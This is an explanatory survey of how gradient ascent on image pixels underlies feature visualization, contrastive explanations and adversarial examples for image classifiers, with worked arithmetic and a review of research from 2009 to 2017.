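# Feature visualization, contrastive explanations and adversarial examples as probes of image classifiers

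## Image classifiers and three ways of questioning them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training sets their millions of numbers by repeated correction on labeled photographs, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given picture gets a given label. Researchers therefore study the trained classifier through images. Feature visualization creates an image that strongly activates some part of the network. A contrastive explanation shows what would have to differ in a picture for the classifier to give another answer. An adversarial example is a slightly altered picture that the classifier gets wrong. People usually use the first two to understand a classifier and the third to attack it or test its defenses, but the same method can produce all three.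 It calculates how a score changes as the pixels change, then changes the pixels accordingly.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a color picture as a list of numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue at each point. Maji (2026) introduces the idea to students with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is 32 points wide and 32 high, with three color values per point, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function that turns these numbers into ten scores. For simplicity, each number can be treated as a separate pixel.

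The function consists of layers of simple parts called neurons. *Neural Networks*, a draft chapter of Torralba, Isola and Freeman's textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* (2024), describes a neuron as multiplying each input by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant called the bias. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to this sum, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Without a nonlinear function, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

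A neuron's output is a number called its activation. Convolutional networks, which are common in image work, apply the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the picture. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel. "Unit" can refer to either a neuron or a channel. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, while those in late layers tend to respond to objects or their parts.

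The last layer gives each class a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. In an example by Krishna and Pratt (2026), logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and after division 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same amount to all three would change nothing. A class can therefore gain probability because its own logit rises or because the others fall.

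### The input gradient

During training, backpropagation works backwards through the layers and computes how much the classifier's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. As the companion chapter *Backpropagation* explains, the algorithm treats weights and pixels alike, as inputs to the same chain of operations. So we can hold the weights fixed and compute how much a chosen score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This list, with one entry per pixel, is the input gradient.

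A positive entry in the gradient means that brightening the pixel raises the score, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. Gradient ascent on the image raises the score by repeatedly adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image and recomputing the gradient. Torralba and colleagues name network visualization and adversarial attacks as applications that adjust the image in this way while holding the weights fixed, and Zemel's *Interpretability* lists the two together among the uses of input gradients.

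The input gradient of a single weighted sum is its weights, whatever the image. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, because ReLUs that output zero for one image may be active for another. Near any given image, though, a weighted sum whose weights are the gradient at that image approximates the network well. Slides from *CS 4803 / 7643*, a deep learning course at Georgia Tech, derive this from the Taylor series, the usual way of replacing a curve with its tangent.

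### Distances and natural images

Contrastive explanations and adversarial examples both involve small changes to an image, and the size of a change can be measured in several ways. The L1 distance between two images is the sum of the absolute changes in all pixels. The L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest absolute change in any pixel. If three pixels change by 0.3, −0.4 and 0, the L1 distance is 0.7, the L2 distance is 0.5 and the L-infinity distance is 0.4.

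None of these measures tracks what people see. Another set of slides from *CS 4803 / 7643* shows three altered copies of a photograph, all at the same L2 distance from the original, with a warning that pixel distances "are not informative". Shifting a finely textured photograph sideways by one pixel can greatly change thousands of pixel values, though a person would still see the same photograph.

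With 256 brightness levels per number, there are about 10^7398 possible arrays of CIFAR-10 size, and nearly all of them look like television static rather than photographs. Natural images occupy a tiny part of this space. Researchers call this part the data manifold and picture it as a thin, curved sheet in a very large room. Turning a dog's head or dimming the light moves an image along the sheet, whereas changing pixels independently soon moves it off.

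The classifier has learned from realistic images, but its formula gives a score to every possible combination of pixel values. Fleuret's course handout *Optimizing inputs* illustrates the problem with human heights. If men are taller than women on average and both heights follow bell curves, a person three meters tall is far more likely to be a man than a person two meters tall is, even though almost no man is three meters tall. A system that has only learned to tell the classes apart can therefore be most certain about things that do not exist, and a search for the highest score will move towards them.

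### What people ask with each method

Feature visualization addresses the question "what does this unit respond to?" In the 1950s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied the same question in a cat's visual cortex. They recorded cells while showing the cat many images, and found one that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) starts from this experiment. One could similarly search a large collection for the photographs that most activate a unit in a classifier. But if the best photograph shows a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to either. Activation maximization instead searches the space of all images for one that makes the unit's activation as large as possible. Researchers call this feature visualization when they want to show people the result, and they then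 usually constrain the image so that it stays readable.

A contrastive explanation shows why a classifier assigned an input to one class rather than another. It often uses a counterfactual, the closest alternative input that would have been assigned to the other class. For images, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) defines the task as identifying how a picture that a system assigns to one class could change so that the system would output a different, specified class. The paper's technique finds regions of a second photograph to paste into the first, so gradient ascent on pixels is only one way to produce a contrastive explanation.

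Adversarial examples are used to ask what small change to an image produces an error. Fleuret demonstrates this in a few lines of code with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The code takes fifteen steps along the gradient to raise the network's error on a photograph it had correctly labeled as a Weimaraner, a breed of dog. After two steps the label was "Labrador retriever", after five "brush kangaroo", and from the seventh on "sundial". The L2 norm of the final change was 1.02 percent of the image's, and a person could not see the difference. In a second photograph, a change of 0.27 percent switched the label from "desktop computer" to "desk".

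Fleuret also tried 1,000 random changes at least as large as the adversarial one, and none altered the label. The network was insensitive to changes of this size in almost every direction, and the adversarial change, found by following the gradient, was one of the rare exceptions.

### A shared template

All three searches fit one formula. Write x for the image to be found, x₀ for the starting image, S for the chosen score, R for a measure of how unnatural an image looks and D for a distance:

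maximize S(x) − λ·R(x) − μ·D(x, x₀), with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The nonnegative numbers λ and μ set how much each penalty counts. Nguyen and colleagues write activation maximization with only the first two terms. Christoph Molnar gives a formula for adversarial examples in the chapter *Adversarial Examples* of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning. It amounts to the first and third terms, since it minimizes the mismatch with the desired class plus a constant times the size of the change. Molnar calls it "almost identical" to the formula for counterfactual explanations and describes adversarial examples as counterfactuals meant to deceive.

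| | Starting image | Target | Penalty for unnatural images | Penalty for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Usually random noise | High activation of a unit, or a high logit | Usually | None |
| Contrastive explanation by counterfactual | The picture in question | The other class scores above the present one | Often | Yes |
| Adversarial example | A correctly classified picture | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | Usually none | Yes, or a fixed limit |

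The rows describe common practice, and researchers sometimes combine the methods. To see how a network separates two similar antelopes, the impala and the hartebeest, Nguyen and colleagues suggest synthesizing an image that raises the impala unit and lowers the hartebeest unit. This is a feature visualization with a contrastive target. The target needs a contrast or something similar because maximizing one logit can also raise others. For example, an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too.

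Maximizing a class's probability instead of its logit would take the rival classes into account, but the gradient of the probability contains the probability itself as a factor. When that probability starts near zero, the search has almost no gradient to follow. Molnar recommends the logit. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the probability, which takes account of the rival classes without the vanishing factor.

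The second and third rows differ mainly in one column. Without a penalty for unnatural images, a search for a counterfactual easily produces an adversarial example instead. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) report in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based methods are prone to this, and they restrict their own search to a low-dimensional manifold.

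In the chapter *Learned Features*, Molnar explains that feature visualization and adversarial examples both maximize the activation of a unit. An adversarial search maximizes the unit for an incorrect class and starts from the image to be altered, while feature visualization, depending on the approach, starts from random noise. This summary is right, but the starting image is not the only difference. A search that starts from a photograph and keeps increasing the activation will eventually produce an image unlike the photograph, so an adversarial search also needs a distance penalty, a fixed limit or an early stop.

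### A worked example with four pixels

Lecturers often shrink the picture until the arithmetic fits on a slide, as Krishna (2026) does with four pixels and three classes. Two classes, A and B, are enough here. Let the score be the logit of A minus the logit of B, so that a positive score means A and a negative one B. The weights are (2, −1, 0.5, 0), the bias is −0.5 and the image is (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9). The score is then

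2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.5,

and the classifier answers B, with a probability of about 0.38 for A.

Activation maximization searches for the image with the highest score. The gradient equals the weights, so the search raises the first and third pixels to 1 and lowers the second to 0. The fourth has no effect on the score. The result is (1, 0, 1, anything), with a score of 2 and a probability for A of about 0.88. A search from random noise leaves the fourth pixel at its random value, and a search from the original image leaves it at 0.9. The two results are otherwise identical, so the starting image hardly matters without a penalty on distance.

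For a counterfactual or an adversarial example, the search can stop as soon as the score reaches zero, the boundary between B and A. The shortfall is 0.5. The cheapest way to make it up depends on the distance:

| Distance | Smallest change that reaches a score of zero | Size with 4 pixels | Size with 40,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Raise the first pixel alone by 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L2 | Add about (0.19, −0.10, 0.05, 0) | 0.22 | 0.0022 |
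| L-infinity | Move each weighted pixel by about 0.14, up or down | 0.14 | 0.000014 |

Under L1, the best change alters only the pixel with the largest weight, by 0.5/2 = 0.25. Under L2, the best change is proportional to the weights, so it points along the gradient. L-infinity measures only the largest change to any pixel, so every pixel with a nonzero weight may as well move by the full amount, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so that amount is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. One gradient has thus produced four different images, the maximizing one and three at the boundary. The three at the boundary would give quite different explanations of why the answer was B. Under L1 the explanation would be a single dark pixel, while under L-infinity it would be three pixels equally.

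The right-hand column of the table repeats the same four weights 10,000 times, for an image of 40,000 pixels. If the image repeats too and the bias stays the same, the score remains −0.5, because the weighted pixels in each group of four happen to cancel out. The absolute weights now sum to 35,000, so the score reaches the boundary if every pixel changes by about 0.000014 in the direction that pushes the score that way. Each change has a negligible effect, but the effects add up over 40,000 pixels. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, which is hundreds of times larger than the change to each pixel.

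The effects of random changes mostly cancel rather than add up in this way. In 40,000 dimensions, a random change with the same L2 size as the best one typically moves the score about one two-hundredth as far. That fits what Fleuret saw with the 1,000 random changes.

The drop in the last row depends on the weights staying the same size as the number of pixels grows. If each weight shrank to a ten-thousandth of its value, the L-infinity change would return to 0.14. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real classifiers resemble the case where the weights keep their size.

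Real networks are also nonlinear, unlike the example. If a ReLU follows the weighted sum, an image with a score of −0.5 gives an output of zero and a gradient of zero, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow from that image. More generally, the gradient at one image is reliable only for nearby images. A long search has to recompute it at every step, and the result can depend on the starting image. No single gradient or synthesized image describes a deep network completely, the way the weights (2, −1, 0.5, 0) describe the small classifier.

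The four numbers also come without a true label, so the arithmetic alone can't determine whether the classifier's answer is correct. Raising the first pixel by slightly more than 0.25 changes the answer from B to A, which is an error if the altered picture still shows a B but correct if it now shows an A.

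## Activation maximization and adversarial examples, 2009 to 2017

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximization four years before anyone reported adversarial examples for deep networks. Researchers could already display what a first-layer unit responds to, since its weights form a small picture. For higher layers they had only rougher methods, such as adding up the weight pictures of the lower units most strongly connected to a given unit, which ignores the nonlinear functions in between.

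The Montreal group instead searched for the image x that maximizes the unit's activation h(x) among all images of one fixed length ρ:

maximize h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

The length ‖x‖ is the L2 distance from an all-zero image. Without a limit on this length, the search would never end for a first-layer unit, because doubling every pixel value doubles the unit's weighted sum. With the limit, the best image for such a unit is its own weights, rescaled. Activation maximization therefore agrees with the older method of viewing weights as images in the first layer, and it also works in higher layers.

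The group ran gradient ascent from random pixel values between 0 and 1, rescaling the image after each step to the average norm of the training images. They stopped when the activation hardly rose any more. Pixel values could leave the range from 0 to 1, and forcing them back into it made the pictures worse.

Erhan and colleagues tried activation maximization on networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced pseudo-digits, and some units in the patch networks produced corners. For most units, nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised the group, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starts no longer led to the same pattern, and the group suspected that the method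 had worked before only because the images were so simple.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) produced understandable pictures from a classifier of ordinary photographs. They trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million labeled photographs from ImageNet, divided into 1,000 classes. Each output corresponded to a labeled class, so they could generate an image for any class they chose. Instead of fixing the image's length, they penalized it, maximizing S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S(x) is the class score for image x. They started from the average training image. Each resulting picture combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

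The same paper also used the gradient to rank the pixels of a given photograph. The pixels with the largest gradient entries "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and used them to locate objects in a public competition. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, but their network had been trained without any object locations.

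### Random directions and invisible changes

The quoted description would serve equally well as instructions for an attack. In the same month, December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) used the gradient for an attack and gave adversarial examples their name. The paper also questioned whether single units are worth studying.

A layer's activations on an image form a list of numbers, one per unit. Adding up these numbers with random weights measures the activations along a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues collected the held-out images with the highest values for single units and for random directions. In a digit classifier, the images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were almost all 5s. The two kinds of collection looked equally meaningful, so the group concluded that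 the layer as a whole, rather than its individual units, carries the meaning.

If that is right, an image that maximizes one unit shows an arbitrary part of what the layer computes. But the evidence was judged by eye, and a reader who looks for a common theme in ten images of digits will usually find one. In 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that single units were interpretable more often than random directions. In *Feature Visualization*, published the same year in the online journal *Distill*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than units did.

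For the attack, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l. They couldn't solve this exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine, on an approximation:

minimize c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label l. They searched for a value of c at which the network gave the altered image that label. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. In the best-known examples, AlexNet labels several altered photographs "ostrich", including one of a school bus. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

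Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, but a network still labeled 51 percent of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

The examples also fooled other networks, which an accident of one training run wouldn't explain. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They made adversarial examples for one network and enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. These examples fooled a network of another design trained on the same half 98 percent of the time, and a network trained on the other half 43 percent of the time. Random noise of that size caused errors less than 3 percent of the time. Before the changes were enlarged, the examples fooled these two networks only 26.2 and 5.9 percent of the time, so the smallest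 changes were fairly specific to the network they were made for.

To see where the sensitivity could arise, the group calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can enlarge a change. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 800,000. They allow a small change to become a large one as it passes through the network, but they don't prove that any actual change grows that much.

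### The linear account

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets that are too rare to appear in a test set but close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers are sparse among the reals but close to every real number. This fitted a common belief that deep networks fail because they are too nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the networks fail because they are too linear.

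Goodfellow and colleagues' argument generalizes the 40,000-pixel example in the previous section. If a weighted sum has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. ReLU networks consist of such sums and a function that is linear on either side of zero. Designers chose these parts because nearly linear networks are easy to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this near-linearity also makes the networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

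If so, a single step should be enough. They computed the gradient of the training error J once and moved every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of J at x).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which applies the L-infinity change from the example with four pixels to a whole network. It gave the following results on test images:

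| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer classifier | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout networks, like ReLU networks, are piecewise linear. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible on a digit, but people can still read the digit easily. On an ImageNet photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an image file can store, changed the class predicted by GoogLeNet, a much deeper network than AlexNet.

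When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the sign direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong answers filled one long stretch rather than small pockets. An attack therefore needs only roughly the right direction, not a precise spot. Linearity would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if networks trained on similar data all resemble the same linear classifier. In a test of this idea, a single-layer classifier gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network in 84.6 percent of the cases where both erred. An RBF network, whose units respond only near a learned point, matched the maxout network's wrong answer in 54.3 percent of the cases where both erred. The RBF network also made many mistakes under attack, but with an average confidence of only 1.2 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain every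 shared error.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" includes a small experiment that matters more than its others for reading gradients as explanations. A linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent. The fast gradient sign method, which is exact for a linear classifier, raised the error rate to 99 percent. The attack pattern consists only of the signs of the classifier's weights, yet the paper reports that people would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. A gradient can therefore be faithful to the classifier without meaning anything to a person.

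Goodfellow and colleagues then mixed freshly generated adversarial examples into the training of a larger maxout network. Its error on adversarial examples was 17.9 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for the same kind of network without this training. Training with random noise of the same size instead gave an error between 86 and 91 percent. The weights of the adversarially trained network also became "significantly more localized and interpretable", an early hint of a link between robustness and interpretability that other groups studied from 2018 on.

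### Fooling images

Adversarial examples start from a real picture, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested how a classifier labels pictures that show nothing. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these at random, alters a copy slightly, and replaces the stored image with the copy for any class in which it scores higher.

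They represented images in two ways. In one, the algorithm changed each pixel independently. In the other, it changed a small network that computes a pixel's color from its position, using functions such as sines and bell curves, which produce repetition and symmetry. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used this second encoding to evolve recognizable objects by choosing the pictures they liked.

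Evolving independent pixels and evolving pattern-drawing networks both soon produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labeled with 99.99 percent confidence. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the independent pixels reached a median confidence of only 21.59 percent across the classes, although 45 classes had an image at 99 percent or more. The pattern-drawing networks reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7 percent for real photographs that the classifier labeled correctly.

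The patterns were not arbitrary. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Many repeated one element across the whole picture, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects, since real photographs rarely contain endless rows of the same part. (Some of the images later won an award at a juried student art exhibition.)

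They also tried ordinary gradient ascent on the class probability, which reached 99.99 percent confidence with mostly unrecognizable images. Adding a length penalty like Simonyan and colleagues' lowered the average confidence to about 98.6 percent and made the images more recognizable, moving them from fooling images towards feature visualizations.

Their explanation resembles the point about three-meter people in the previous section. The region that a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the part the training images occupy, and the classifier labels points deep inside that region with high confidence.

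To test whether a classifier could learn to reject such images, the group added a class for fooling images, retrained the networks and evolved new images against them. On digits, fifteen rounds of this didn't help. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder images into the new class, so it had learned to detect the drawing style.

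Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that fooling a classifier takes much less effort. Their CIFAR-10 network confidently labeled random static 93.4 percent of the time. One gradient step from the static produced a chosen class in 75.3 percent of attempts on average. They concluded that the rich structure in the evolved images came from how the search drew them and was not needed to fool the network. This is compatible with the removal experiment, because stitching raises the score for "baseball", as do countless patterns without it. Whether a search returns a readable pattern depends largely on how it draws and constrains the image.

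### Why the search produces noise

Without constraints, gradient ascent on a photograph classifier tends to produce high-frequency patterns, in which brightness jumps from one pixel to the next. The linear account explains why such patterns can have large effects, but not why the gradient favors fine detail over broad shapes.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, gave a tentative explanation of why backpropagation might amplify fine detail. The first layer of their network contained edge detectors of different fineness. Natural images have more energy in broad patterns than in fine ones, and the five coarsest detectors had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. For both kinds to influence the next layer, the weights from the fine detectors probably have to be larger. Backpropagation to the pixels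 multiplies by those same weights, so it would strengthen the fine patterns. The group had not measured the weights for this purpose and called for more study.

Olah and colleagues point to another part of the network, the strided convolutions. Many convolutional layers are strided, meaning that they apply their neurons only at every second position or so, which shrinks the grid of activations. If a neuron covers three pixels in a row and moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls under two neighboring placements, while the pixels in between fall under one. If all weights and incoming gradients are equal, the pixels receive gradients of 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, a stripe pattern unrelated to the image. In two dimensions, the overlaps form a checkerboard.

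Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, had traced the same pattern in generated images to this kind of overlap. Image generators enlarge a coarse grid into a fine one, and backpropagation through a strided convolution performs the same operation. Pooling layers have a similar effect. Max pooling passes on only the largest activation in each window, so during backpropagation one position in the window receives the whole gradient and the rest receive none.

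These explanations can all be true. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the patterns, but they consider the patterns closely related to adversarial examples. They also note that a long search does reveal some of what a unit detects, beneath the noise.

### What to maximize

Before dealing with the noise, one has to choose what the image should activate. Olah and colleagues compare five objectives, illustrated on GoogLeNet:

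| Objective | What the search maximizes | What the image can show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One activation at one position | The neuron's pattern in one place |
| Channel | The activations of a channel at all positions | The same pattern all over the image |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer | Whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class logit | The class's score before the softmax | Evidence for the class |
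| Class probability | The class's share after the softmax | The class as opposed to its rivals |

The layer objective became famous before the others. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) applied it to ordinary photographs in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. Because the objective squares each activation, and the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, the units that are already most active get the strongest push. If part of a cloud slightly activates units for birds, the first step makes it more birdlike, which activates those units more, and after many rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky. Lower layers add strokes and ornaments in the same way, and higher layers add whole objects. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recall in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that Google released the code as DeepDream and it "grew into a small art movement".

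DeepDream starts from a photograph and does not target a wrong label, so its images are neither standard feature visualizations nor adversarial examples. They depend on the photograph as well as the network. The Google team also ran the procedure from random noise, repeatedly zooming in, so that the objects in the images could come only from the network.

Researchers disagreed about why class probabilities make poor objectives. Simonyan and colleagues got less distinct images when they maximized probabilities, and blamed the fact that the search can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes. Olah and colleagues suggested that the softmax might also be hard to optimize through, but they saw no improvement from a mathematically equivalent form that should be easier to optimize. The logarithm of the probability, which Nguyen and colleagues prefer, worked well in searches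 with a strong learned model of natural images, and Olah and colleagues agree that such a model solves the problem.

### From no constraint to real photographs

Olah and colleagues arrange earlier methods on a spectrum by how strongly they constrain the search for an image. An unconstrained search finds adversarial examples, while the most constrained search is limited to the photographs in a data set. The methods in between use an image prior, which is any constraint or learned model that pushes the result towards natural images.

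The simplest priors suppress high frequencies, which are the fine patterns in an image. One method subtracts a penalty for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels, which is high for an image like a checkerboard. Another blurs the image slightly between gradient steps. Blurring weakens fine patterns most, so only those that the gradient keeps restoring survive. Both methods weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages pixels only with neighbors of similar color, weakens edges somewhat less.

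Yosinski and colleagues combined a blur with three other operations. In each round the image takes a gradient step and then passes through an operation r that makes it a little more regular:

x ← r(x + η · gradient),

where η is the step size. Besides blurring, r could shrink all pixel values towards zero, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. It could set the faintest pixels to zero, so that the background doesn't fill with faint patterns that each add a little to the activation. Or it could do the same to the pixels that contribute least, with the contribution estimated as the pixel's value times its gradient. The group tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that produced different styles of picture. They report that one can guess the class from these pictures in nearly every case.

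Yosinski and colleagues picked the settings by looking at the results, so the pictures are readable partly because of that choice. But blurring and shrinking add no information about gorillas, so if a search constrained only by those two operations produces a gorilla, the gorilla must have come from the network. They used this to argue against the common view that classifiers learn only the features that distinguish classes, such as a jaguar's spots, and ignore others, such as its four legs. Some of their synthesized beetles had coherent structure across more than 100 pixels. They concluded that earlier searches had failed to show such structure because those searches used priors that were too weak.

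A different remedy makes the image robust to small movements. Before each gradient step, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so the search has to find one that activates the unit despite these changes. The checkerboard in the gradient stays fixed to the network's grid. If the image moves by one pixel, light squares fall where dark ones were, so over many steps the contributions largely cancel. But a dog's ear is still recognizable after a one-pixel shift. In each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

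### Ascent in a different basis

Their most technical remedy keeps the same objective but adjusts Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that make up the image, instead of pixels. It also rescales the coefficients so that each frequency has the same energy in typical photographs.

Suppose that the typical strength of a wave in photographs is 1/f, where f is its frequency. The program stores a number z for each wave and gives the wave a strength of z/f. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is the gradient for the wave's strength divided by f. Converting the change in z back to a change in strength divides by f again, so in plain gradient ascent the strength changes in proportion to its gradient divided by f². For the same gradient, a wave with ten times the frequency therefore grows a hundred times more slowly. Broad shapes form first, and fine detail appears only where the gradient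 keeps pointing toward it over many steps.

Colors need similar treatment. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so Olah and colleagues measure these correlations in the training set and search in color coordinates that vary independently. Engineers call such a change of coordinates preconditioning.

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how distance is measured, as the example with four pixels showed. Olah and colleagues compare three such directions for the same unit and image. The ordinary gradient is the steepest direction under L2 distance. The direction for L-infinity, which the fast gradient sign method uses, contains more high-frequency noise, and the direction in the new coordinates contains less. All three raise the activation. An attacker and a researcher who wants a readable picture can therefore start from the same gradient and move in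 different directions only because they measure distance differently.

The new coordinates in principle change only the search's path, since every image that was a peak before is still a peak, and the fine patterns that raise the activation are all still available. But the search never seems to arrive at a peak. Olah and colleagues found that activations kept rising as they took exponentially more steps, and they couldn't tell whether the preconditioner just speeds up the search or steers it to different peaks.

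### Learned generators

None of these hand-made priors ensures that the parts of an image fit together. A search for "bell pepper" may scatter several pieces of pepper over the picture. In 2016, Nguyen and others therefore used a second network, called a generator, to produce the images, a method described in the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues. They treated the 4,096 activations in a late layer of a classifier as a code for an image and trained the generator to reconstruct images from such codes. They trained it partly against another network that learned to distinguish generated images from real ones, an arrangement called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

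To visualize a unit, the program starts from a code, which the generator turns into an image, and passes that image to the classifier under study. Backpropagation through both networks gives a gradient, which the program uses to change the code instead of the pixels. The search can therefore only reach images that the generator can produce. The colors and overall shapes were much better than in earlier methods, but the images for each unit varied little and resembled the nine real photographs that activated it most.

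A successor, Plug and Play Generative Networks, treated the search as sampling from a probability distribution. Each step follows two gradients and adds a little random noise for variety. One gradient is that of log p(y|x), the classifier's log probability for class y, and the other is that of log p(x), which measures how likely the image is to occur at all. The program applies all three parts to the code and learns which codes are typical from a network trained to remove noise from them. The survey uses this formula to compare the older methods. A length penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped p(x) centered on the average image. A search without a prior treats all pixel arrays as equally likely and produces an adversarial example or a fooling image.

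A generator trained on photographs may add details that the classifier has never learned. If it always draws peppers with stalks, a stalk in the picture is no evidence that the classifier responds to stalks. A blur, by contrast, could not have added the stalk. Olah and colleagues warn that with learned priors it may be unclear whether a detail came from the generator or the classifier, and the survey raises the same concern.

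Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the generator's own biases shape the images. They trained a classifier on photographs with swapped color channels, then visualized its units with a generator trained on ordinary photographs. The images came out in the swapped colors, so the generator could produce unnatural images that matched what the classifier had learned, at least when the difference was this large. The test doesn't show whether a stalk in an image comes from the generator or the classifier, because the generator's bias and the classifier's training data both favor it. The generator's influence became a more pressing question when other groups later built much stronger image priors.

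### Units with several meanings

A realistic image can still mislead by showing only part of what a unit responds to. The unit for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the parking lot. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) suspected that a single search mixes such cases, producing fragments of different scenes in different parts of the image. Starting from different random points didn't help much because, as Erhan and colleagues had found, the results were often similar.

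Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its center and used that blurry average as the starting point in searching for an image that strongly activates the class's unit. For the "bell pepper" unit, this produced several distinct pictures, including a red pepper on a white background and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", the classifier labeled some of the synthesized images "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store". Many real photographs in that class also show little besides fruit. Because the starting images come from the training photographs, the method can only find varieties that those photographs contain.

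Olah and colleagues instead make several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image they compute a table with an entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of (activation of i × activation of j).

An image's Gram matrix is a table that records which channels are active together, regardless of position, so two images that show the same pattern in different places count as alike. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of every pair of images. The search maximizes this term together with the activation.

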